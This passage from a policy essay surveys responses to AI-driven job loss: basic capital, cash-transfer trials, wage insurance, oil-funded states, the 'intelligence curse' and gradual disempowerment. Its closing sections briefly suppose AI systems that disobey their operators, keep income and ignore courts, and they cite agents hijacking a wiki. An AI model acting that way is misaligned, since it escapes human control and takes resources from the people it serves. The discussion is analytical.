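The order of the middle options depends on the details. If the $7 trillion of shares in the Sanders fund went to individuals, each American would own about $20,600 worth. A president with a friendly Senate then couldn't redirect the votes by appointing new commissioners. But most small shareholders don't vote, so founders might face less opposition than they would from a commission with half the votes. The type of share also matters, because people who owned Anthropic's ordinary shares would have a claim on profits but little power against the founders' 50.1%.

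Universal basic capital also needs a rule for people who are born later. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so giving each one $20,600 in shares would take $74 billion of shares a year. If shares returned to the state when their owner died, about 3.1 million deaths a year would supply $64 billion. If shares went to heirs instead, the government would have to find nearly all the shares for newborns elsewhere, and some families would accumulate more than others.

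Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested basic income and universal capital accounts as possible responses if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. People could buy shares with a basic income, but Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead. People might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people gaining too much political power, but individuals would ignore that benefit when deciding what to buy. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers.

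But people know their own needs. Someone with debts or a sick child may need $1,000 now much more than shares that pay $50 a year.

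## Cash without work: the OpenResearch trial and income insurance

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, with no conditions. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied how the money affected the recipients' work.

The research group OpenResearch organised the trial. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had often said that people might need some form of basic income as AI took their jobs.

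### How the trial worked

Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income in 2019 was at most three times the federal poverty line. The organisers excluded households that received certain disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments could have made them lose that support. The average household had three members and an income of $29,900. About 58% of participants had a job.

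The researchers selected 3,000 people from the eligible applicants, partly at random and partly to get a mix of incomes and ethnic groups. Everyone received $50 a month while enrolment continued. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 stayed on $50 and served as the control group. Because chance decided who got the larger payment, later differences between the groups should come from the money.

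Response rates were unusually high, with 96% of participants answering the last main survey. The researchers could also check most participants' earnings in reports that employers had filed with the state.

| | Effect of receiving $1,000 a month instead of $50 |
|---|---|
| Participation in the labour market | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Hours of work | 1 to 2 fewer a week |
| Participant's income, without the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
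| Average spell without a job | 8.6 months instead of 7.8 |
| Quality of jobs | No change |
| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year, then no difference |

Partners cut their hours by about as much as participants did. For every dollar of the transfer, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. The larger payment was worth an extra $11,400 a year, so the average household lost about $3,300 of other income and its total income rose by roughly $8,100.

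Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour, though supporters of basic income often hope that recipients will hold out for a better job. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one. Younger participants may have studied more. Households spent nearly all the money as it arrived, mainly on everyday goods and services.

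Recipients' stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both then returned to the control group's level. In a companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health in surveys or blood tests. Recipients reported more disabilities that limited their work, perhaps because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses.

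The last main survey took place a few months before the payments ended, so these results don't show how people coped afterwards. The researchers asked participants for permission to follow their administrative records for 30 years. Those records should show any benefits that take years to appear, such as those from extra education.

A fall of 5% to 6% in hours and earnings matters for a government that wants to introduce a basic income today. It would matter much less if AI did most cognitive work, because output would depend less on people's hours, and anyone who worked less would leave more work for others. The fading effect on wellbeing is more worrying, because it suggests that people get used to extra money quickly.

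### Trials with different results

Several other American trials found little or no effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with these:

| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Effect on work or income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 years | 1,000 people | Moderate fall in hours and income |
| Compton Pledge | $450 on average | 2 years | 695 households | Moderate fall in other income |
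| Baby's First Years | $333 | 6 years | 400 mothers | None found on employment |
| Chelsea Eats | $400 | 9 months | 1,067 people | None found on employment or hours |

The smaller payments may explain much of the difference. In Baby's First Years, the control group received $20 a month, so the larger payment was worth an extra $3,756 a year. In the OpenResearch trial, participants' own income fell by 16 cents for each dollar they were given. At that rate, a mother in Baby's First Years would earn about $600 less a year, a drop that could easily go undetected in a trial of 1,000 mothers. The Compton result is harder to explain, because households there also reduced their consumption, while OpenResearch participants spent more.

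### Why a trial can't stand in for a national basic income

Participants knew when the payments would stop, and the organisers reminded them five times in the final year. Someone who expects to need a job in 2023 has a good reason not to quit one in 2021. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work more than the trial did.

The trial also paid only one person per household. A national basic income of $12,000 a year for each person would give the average household in the study $36,000, more than its total income in 2019. People might respond differently to three payments than they did to one.

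The trial's thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, including those around Dallas and Chicago, were too few to affect rents or wages. If everyone in a city received $1,000 a month and builders added no homes, landlords could charge more. A tenant whose rent rose by $300 would have only $700 of the payment left. If all of a restaurant's staff wanted shorter hours, the owner might raise pay or buy a machine.

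The money also came from outside the counties, so nobody there paid higher taxes to fund it. A national scheme would have to tax some people to pay others, and the people taxed might work or invest less.

But the biggest difference from an automated economy is that jobs were still available. Participants could work fewer hours and later change their minds, and their neighbours still went to work. A trial like this can't show how people would live on a payment that had permanently replaced their wages.

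### What people lose besides pay

Better evidence on life without work comes from people who have already stopped working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review for Google DeepMind by Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), covers studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and others.

Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction, harms their mental and physical health, and raises their risk of death. Studies of factory closures and mass layoffs make it likely that the job loss causes much of this, since one worker's poor health wouldn't close a whole plant. The harm goes beyond lost income and grows the longer people are out of work. Their day-to-day mood often holds up, though, perhaps because many people don't enjoy their jobs much.

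Retirees usually do well without work if they chose to stop. They face some risk of cognitive decline and may lose a little of their sense of purpose, but volunteering and similar activities help with both. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects a retired person to have a job.

So mass joblessness might hurt each person less than unemployment does now, because being out of work would no longer set anyone apart. Chan and colleagues expect norms about work to change eventually, but to persist in the short term and wherever only some people lose their jobs. The second case would apply if AI took over office work while robots lagged behind, since unemployed accountants would still live among electricians with plenty of work.

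The vast majority of lottery winners keep their jobs even after large wins, which shows how much people value work for reasons other than pay. Some studies find that winners earn less afterwards, so this isn't evidence that money has no effect. A basic income makes it easier to leave a bad job, but it doesn't provide work for people who want a job and can't find one. Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from not having a choice.

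Depending on someone else's money carries another risk. Spouses who rely on a partner's income can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship, and they are in trouble if the support ends. People who lived on government payments would face similar risks.

Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material support such as a basic income is "valuable but highly insufficient". That seems right for the transition, but it is less certain for a society in which almost nobody works, because nearly all the evidence comes from places where most working-age adults have jobs or could get one.

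Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, goes further in *On AI* (2026), arguing that full employment should be the goal and that supporters of universal payments have treated permanently higher joblessness as something to accept. But if wages fell below the cost of living, as they might under full automation, a government could keep everyone in work only by subsidising or creating jobs. People might then need a large transfer anyway, and the government would have to decide whether to tie it to a job.

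### Insurance for the move to another job

If most displaced workers can find new jobs, they need temporary help more than a lifelong income. One form is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. The economist Robert Litan has long promoted it, mainly because people can lose far more from years of lower pay than from months of unemployment (Brookings, *Wage insurance*, 2016).

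Suppose someone earning $60,000 is out of work for six months and then takes a job that pays $48,000. They lose $30,000 in pay while unemployed, before any benefits, and then $12,000 a year in the new job, or $120,000 over ten years. Unemployment insurance covers part of the $30,000 but none of the loss from the lower salary.

In 2026 Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, presented the details and costs of a way to protect workers from disruption by AI. An older design, from Brookings' *Insuring America’s Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, shows how the wage insurance part of such support can work:

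- Full-time workers would qualify if they permanently lost their jobs and found new ones at lower pay.
- The government would pay half of the difference in earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for two years.
- The programme would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year.

The worker in the example would receive $6,000 a year, or $12,000 in all. The product manager in Citrini's memo, whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000, would reach the cap and get back about 7% of the loss. So this design suits workers who take a moderate pay cut much better than well-paid professionals whose skills have lost most of their value.

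Wage insurance would remain affordable at higher spending. Paying ten million people the full $10,000 would cost $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. But it pays only people who have found a job, so it would give nothing to the 18% of cognitive workers who are unemployed in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States (2026) reviews the evidence on this kind of support. An American study found that wage insurance got people back to work sooner, so that lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax receipts covered its cost. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American result might not hold if jobs were generally scarce, because an insured worker who takes a job quickly may only be keeping someone else from getting it.

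Retraining has a mixed record too. Traditional government programmes have often done little, while shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Those courses work because employers want the people who finish them. If a million office workers trained for the same few occupations, there would be too few jobs for them, much as there were too few vans for the electricians in Kording and Marinescu's model.

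### When insurance stops being enough

People can receive unemployment insurance without finding a new job, but funding it depends on most people having one. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains that such schemes usually need contributions from a large majority of the workforce to pay for benefits.

Suppose the benefit replaces half of a person's pay, everybody earned the same, and people still in work pay for it all. If a share $u$ of the workforce is unemployed, the contribution rate has to be

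$$c = \frac{0.5\,u}{1-u}$$

| Workforce without a job | Contribution from those still in work |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% of pay |
| 10% | 5.6% of pay |
| 25% | 16.7% of pay |
| 50% | 50% of pay |

At 10% unemployment the scheme is affordable. At 25% it would cost workers a sixth of their pay on top of existing taxes, and at 50% it would leave them with no more than the people they supported. The scheme has no exact point of failure, and a government could extend it by taxing capital. But it would then be redistributing income from owners more than insuring workers against a shared risk.

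How long people stay unemployed matters as much as how many are unemployed. American studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. That is a good reason to extend benefits in a slump, but an extension doesn't help someone whose occupation has disappeared and who will still be looking when it runs out. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would need other policies, partly for this reason.

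*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) therefore proposes two levels of support. If AI causes only short spells of unemployment, workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness becomes widespread and lasting, the government would guarantee an income and do less to push people towards work. It would be hard to tell the two situations apart early enough, since both begin with people losing their jobs.

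### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's framework uses the unemployment rate to decide when stronger measures should begin.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, basic support for people who don't qualify for them, measures to slow displacement |
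| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or public ownership of shares |

The investment accounts come first because they need years to grow. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that existing accounts of this type can hold only index funds, and proposes letting them hold shares in AI companies. (Anthropic is itself such a company, so it would gain some new shareholders.)

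The support at 10% unemployment would cover young people who have never had a job, whom ordinary insurance misses because they haven't earned any benefits. AI's clearest effect on employment so far has been on this group. They could receive monthly payments after searching for work for some time, and would get more if they took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching or infrastructure.

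At the highest level, Anthropic would gradually replace benefits based on past salaries with one common minimum. It makes little sense to pay a former lawyer three times as much as a former clerk for ten years if neither is likely to work again. Beyond that, the company lists options but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It also warns that some measures that help in a short shock could make a lasting one worse by tying people's income more closely to having a job. Wage insurance pays only people who have found work, yet at the highest level Anthropic would raise its caps and extend its payments.

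A trigger based mainly on the unemployment rate could miss a collapse in office workers' wages. If pay adjusts quickly, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, this can happen while hardly any of them are unemployed. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but doesn't specify what levels should lead to action.

### Google DeepMind's assessments

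Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for Google DeepMind, where both are economists. They judge them by four criteria:

- Agency and democratic empowerment
- Welfare and resilience
- Durability across scenarios
- Feasibility and implementation

These criteria can conflict. Wage insurance is fairly easy to introduce because governments already keep records of earnings, but it doesn't help people who can't find any job. Owning shares might give people more say than receiving a cheque, but small holdings wouldn't support a family next year. A basic income would work at any level of automation but would be very expensive to start before AI had made the country much richer. Any ranking of these policies therefore depends on how much weight each criterion gets, and economists have no special authority to decide how much welfare people should give up for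 agency.

A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It favours a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, with support for selected industries.

Under a negative income tax, people with low earnings receive money from the tax office. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar a person earns:

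| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

This design works in a range of scenarios. Payments rise automatically when earnings fall, and nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss. While most people have jobs, it costs much less than sending everyone $12,000. If wages disappeared altogether, it would become a basic income and cost about the same.

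Its main drawback is that payments shrink as people earn more. A person who earns another $1,000 keeps only $500, even before other taxes, which reduces the reward for working. The OpenResearch payments didn't shrink this way, so the trial can't show how strongly people would react. The US government tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1980, but Vivalt and colleagues point out that people dropped out unevenly and misreported their incomes. These old, flawed trials are weak support for a policy that would have to work in a very different economy.

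The method behind the recommendation is also open to question. The paper scores 24 policies with an automated system of several AI agents. It can apply the same criteria consistently to each policy, but it has no data from an economy without labour, so its scores for that case depend on the assumptions people or models put into it.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on AI companies' plans for redistribution, raises two broader objections, that people usually win social contracts from the powerful by demanding them and that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI would look like. The uncertainty is a reason to prefer policies that adjust automatically, as a negative income tax does. The political objection is harder to answer, because a later Congress could still cut the $12,000, and people without jobs could not go on strike to stop it.

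## Alaska, Norway and the Gulf: whether payments last when the state does not need workers

Some governments already get much of their money from oil instead of from their citizens' work. No country has run without workers, so these states offer the best available evidence on whether a government would keep paying people whose work it didn't need.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect that by default it wouldn't. Their argument runs as follows:

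1. States and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting.
2. A state that lives on taxes therefore gains from good schools, roads and courts, which make people more productive. Educated people with secure rights can also demand more.
3. If AI does the work, the state can live on taxes from AI companies. Educating people or supporting them no longer brings in revenue.
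4. People without wages have little to bargain with. If machines also replace soldiers and police officers, a revolt is no longer much of a threat.
5. A state that still spends heavily on its people may fall behind rivals that put the money into AI.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on income from such resources a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse because two limits on the resource curse may not apply to AI. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people in its ministries and army.

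The argument also bears on Imas's case for human services. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but nobody will pay one if parents have no wages and the state sees no reason to fund schools.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

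They accept that incentives aren't the only thing that shapes a society, because cultures and institutions change slowly. Their claim is mainly about the long run, so a few good decades in one oil state can't refute it.

### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska is a democracy whose state government depends very little on its residents' work. It has no personal income tax or state sales tax. The Alaska Permanent Fund, built from the state's oil revenue, was worth $91.9 billion in its 2026 annual report. The fund's yearly payment to the state, $3.8 billion, made up about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend as they like, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

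Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties must go into the fund's principal, which nobody can spend without another amendment. Legislators can spend the earnings by an ordinary vote, and in 1980 they decided to share some with residents. The first plan would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down, so in 1982 everyone who qualified received the same $1,000, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records.

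State law still contains a formula for the dividend. It takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, which is about one average year's income, and divides half of that among eligible residents. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.36 billion under this formula. Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of it.

Three current and former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the money without a yearly vote. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It ruled that the constitution protects the money going into the fund, but that the dividend must compete with schools and roads for money in each year's budget.

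Alaska hasn't paid the full dividend set by its formula since 2015. The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Payment per person | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula, for the last time |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
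| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature, including energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature, including energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature, including $200 of energy relief |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,650, in line with the formula. That would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. Legislators settled on $1,000 plus the energy relief and gave schools an extra $144 million in the same budget, according to Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*.

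The cut takes a larger share of income from poor households. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, puts the formula amount at roughly $3,900 in *The Friday column*, so each person lost about $2,700. A family of four lost about $10,800, which is 22% of a $50,000 income but 2% of a $500,000 income. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who calls this kind of cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed".

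While the dividend fell from $1,606 in 2019 to $1,200 in 2026, the fund's yearly payment to the state grew. Since 2018, state law has set that payment at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. It was $2.7 billion in the 2019 fiscal year and should reach $4.0 billion in 2027, an increase of almost half, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*.

Alaska only partly fits the intelligence curse. The state hardly taxes its residents' work but still spends money on their schools, though it took much of that money from their dividends. Elected politicians evidently still care what residents want. But a household living on the dividend would have lost half its income in 2016 and again between 2022 and 2024. The dividend may keep shrinking. State senator Jesse Kiehl wants a new formula "so we don't end up at zero, because that's the path", as the Juneau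 Empire's *With bipartisan support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new ‘75/25’ PFD formula* reports.

Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to stop people working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. It found no effect on employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Everyone in the state receives the money at about the same time, and their spending means shops and restaurants need more staff, which may offset some people choosing to work less. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2019) found both effects, and estimated that an extra $1,000 a person shrank the labour market by a net 0.2% over a year.

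These studies fill two gaps in the OpenResearch trial because the dividend has no end date and goes to nearly everyone. But the dividend is about a tenth of the $12,000 basic income costed earlier, too little for almost anyone to live on.

### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway's fund is far larger and pays no dividend. Drago and Laine give its value as over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, the government should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it now estimates at 3%. Three percent of $300,000 is $9,000 per person each year. Norwegians receive this money as public services, so Trammell and Ho class the fund as closer to universal basic services than to a basic income.

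The rule is only a political agreement, so a majority in parliament could abandon it, much as Alaska's legislators abandoned their formula. Governments have spent more than usual in bad years, but the rule has lasted a quarter of a century.

One reason may be that Norway was already well governed before the oil, an advantage few countries could copy quickly. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a press that watched the government closely.

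The other reason may be that most Norwegians still work. About four in five Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have a job, and taxes and other income supply roughly 70% of state revenue. Voters who pay income tax have a reason to care how the government spends money. Norway has shown that a democracy can leave a large fund mostly untouched while most voters have another income, but if most had no wages, they might press for larger withdrawals. At a 3% return, a fund worth $300,000 a person can pay each person $9,000 a year indefinitely, but paying $15,000 a year would empty it in about 31 years.

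### Oman: jobs and services without much say

Oman comes closer to being a state that does not need its citizens' work. Oil and gas supply most of its revenue. Foreigners make up about two fifths of the population and hold most private-sector jobs, while many citizens work for the government. Citizens have received free schooling, free health care and cheap fuel, and have paid no income tax, though Oman plans to tax the highest incomes from 2028. They elect a council with limited powers, but political parties are illegal and the sultan has the final say.

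Ordinary Omanis have done well out of this. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, had one ruler for decades afterwards, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

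Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger each ruler faced. Rulers of oil states prefer to keep the money but spend it on the population if they fear an uprising. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. When protests broke out in 2011, the government promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly benefit for people looking for work.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone in an AI economy. A ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once the threat has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones might prevent such threats altogether.

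Oman also shows that being needed as a worker isn't enough to win rights. Its private sector relies most on migrants, who have fewer rights than citizens and can lose their right to stay. Citizens get the benefits although the economy needs their work less, so people can receive a lot without being needed as workers if they belong to a group that the ruler wants to keep content. Migrants are weak partly because an employer can replace any one of them, though it couldn't easily manage if they all left.

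### What research finds about the resource curse

The evidence for a resource curse is weaker than Drago and Laine's essay suggests. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of minerals. But those minerals are still in the ground, and wars have done enormous damage. The country would probably be poor even without the minerals.

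Economists disagree about how natural resources affect growth. When Tomáš Havránek and colleagues reviewed the research in 2016, about 40% of papers found that resources slowed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found that resources helped. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik offered one explanation in 2006. In their data, resources held back growth where powerful people could easily seize the income, and did little harm where courts and officials prevented this.

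Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, partly because they disagree about what to compare. Oil states are less democratic than other countries on average, but Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some from the 19th century, and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the oil industry and received the money themselves.

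A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway and Alaska fit this pattern. The finding suggests that oil money makes it easier for a government to ignore its people, but that established democracies can usually resist this effect. If so, the United States is at less risk than countries with weak courts or a press controlled by the government.

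### Pensioners, votes and the link with work

Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many people who don't work, such as pensioners. They also describe how support could last if it depended only on the rich. Each rich person would keep paying tax because the others' taxes would fund the courts that enforce the bill against anyone who stopped. Trammell and Ho admit that a shock could upset this arrangement.

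The usual reply is that working people pay for those pensions and expect to draw them later. If 60 of every 100 adults work and the other 40 are retired or disabled, the 60 could outvote the 40, but many of the workers have elderly parents, and nearly all hope to grow old. In a fully automated economy, 5 owners might support 95 people without wages. The owners would never expect to need the payments, and 5 people can organise much more easily than 95.

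But the 95 would have an overwhelming majority at elections. Pensioners can't strike either, and politicians still take great care not to offend them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether votes would still influence governments once voters had no other power.

Democracy may have grown partly because rulers and employers needed large numbers of people, which gives some reason to worry about what happens when they no longer do. Drago and Laine describe how bronze weapons were so scarce that small groups of warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more equal. Trammell and Ho mention a similar argument that industry made it easier for workers to organise, because factories brought them together in cities and employers wanted them to read. Democracy would not necessarily collapse as soon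 as rulers and employers stopped needing so many people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Joblessness could damage democracy sooner, by making people angry. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. Dorrell also suggests that a government living on taxes from a few technology companies might listen more to them. Norway's mix of revenue gives it some protection against that, which a country that taxed mainly AI would lack.

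### How far AI resembles oil

Like oil, AI takes a great deal of capital to develop, and a small number of owners may receive most of the income. But AI also differs from oil in ways that make the oil cases look too hopeful in some respects and too bleak in others.

Norway taxes the profits from its oil fields at 78%, and companies still drill there because the fields can't be moved. Owners of data centres can respond to a high tax by building the next one elsewhere. In most oil states the government also controls the oil, whereas private companies own most AI. So even a government that wanted to share the money from AI might find it harder to collect than oil money.

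Even in Oman, the ruler needs citizens as soldiers and officials. Full automation could remove that need too, which has not happened in any oil state.

AI differs from oil in ways that give some hope. An AI company has to keep ahead of its competitors, while an oil field stays valuable even if its owner does nothing to improve it. If competition made AI cheap, nobody would earn as much from it as oil producers earn from oil. AI companies also need customers with money, while an oil exporter can sell to foreigners and ignore poverty at home. Drago and Laine reply that companies might eventually trade mostly with each other and with governments. The United States, unlike Equatorial Guinea, also had working courts and elections when the money began to arrive.

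The comparison is therefore most useful for the next few decades, while states still need many of their people, and much less useful for full automation.

### Safeguards that the cases support

Alaska is an unusually clear test of legal protection because it protected its fund and its dividend in different ways. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which has been safe for 50 years. The dividend formula is protected only by ordinary law. The state followed it until 2015, but a governor's veto overrode it in 2016, and legislators have set the amount since then. This suggests an AI dividend would be safer if the constitution protected the payment as well as the fund. Drago and Laine suggest two versions of this, a public fund that must distribute a set percentage to citizens and a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs.

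Under such a guarantee, a dividend of $3,650 would have taken about 60% of the fund's $4.0 billion payment for the 2027 fiscal year, leaving much less for schools. A guaranteed payment should therefore be a share of the fund's value that the state can afford in a bad year. The state also needs other taxes to pay for services. Alaska's legislators found the dividend easy to cut partly because they had no income tax to raise.

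The guarantee also has to work when markets fall. Alaska can spend only the fund's realised earnings, such as profits from shares it has sold. The fund's managers warn that this money could run short even while the fund as a whole is very large. They prefer a single fund with a constitutional limit on how much the state can take out each year.

The studies of oil and democracy also suggest that it is better to build strong institutions before the money arrives, and people are in a better position to demand them while their work is still valuable. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, and US dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment after striking in 2024. Neither group could have won these terms if employers had no longer needed them.

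Drago and Laine don't think institutions alone would be enough, because the curse would weaken them too. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, including systems that each work for one person and earn that person an income, which the state could tax. They accept that this would only delay the problem, perhaps by years. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, whereas Assadi proposes giving AI property rights. Any such ban would work only if people kept real control of the courts and ministries that enforced it, even as AI did more of the work there.

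## What AI alignment adds: the Gradual Disempowerment argument

Whether people could control courts and ministries that ran on AI is partly a question of alignment. Researchers use that word for at least three things:

- An AI system does what its operator wants.
- An AI system serves the wider public, including people who have no say over it.
- Firms and states that rely on AI still answer to people.

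An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants while most people gain almost nothing. Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers, who cost it $80 million a year, with an AI system that costs $10 million a year. The system handles claims just as the managers ask, and yearly profit rises by $70 million. If American households own the company in the same proportions as they own shares in general, the poorer half get $700,000 of that in total.

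Suppose an insurer's managers ask its AI system to find every legal excuse to refuse a claim. The system still does what its operator wants, but it works against the policyholders. Today, policyholders could switch to another insurer or complain to a regulator, and some claims handlers might refuse or tell a journalist. These checks weaken if customers have little money, the regulator relies on AI to read the files, and the company has no claims handlers left.

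### Income that belongs to an AI

Households would be worse off still if AI systems stopped obeying their operators and kept the income. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, some of the capital and some of the AI belongs to outsiders, and households receive only the income from the rest. Leaving out taxes and transfers,

$$\text{household income} = W + (1-\zeta_K)\,R + (1-\zeta_{AI})\,P$$

where $W$ is wages, $R$ is the income from physical capital, $P$ is the income from AI services, and $\zeta_K$ and $\zeta_{AI}$ are the outsiders' shares. Say that wages are 10, physical capital earns 70 and AI services earn 20. If outsiders own half of the physical capital and all of the AI, households receive $10 + 35 + 0 = 45$. It makes no difference to them whether the other 55 goes to shareholders abroad or to AI systems that act for themselves.

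A government might find AI systems harder to tax than foreign companies. If a foreign company doesn't pay, the government can seize its local property or negotiate with its home country. Neither would work on an AI system that controlled its own machines and ignored the courts. Token taxes, public shares in AI companies and a basic income all depend on AI that people can direct and tax.

Developers can't yet guarantee this. Groups of AI agents have already done harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites the example of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki in 2026.

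### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. They begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and none of them can function without people. A factory needs healthy workers, and an army needs soldiers who will follow orders. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

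People who lose their wages also lose much of their influence over what firms produce. Households now do about two thirds of all spending. If their share fell to a fifth, firms would earn most of their money from governments and other firms, and would plan around those customers. Competition would also push firms to remove people from decisions. A purchasing department that waits a day for a manager's approval may lose the deal to a rival whose AI decides in seconds.

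Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. People could live comfortably while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, or they could become unable to afford necessities.

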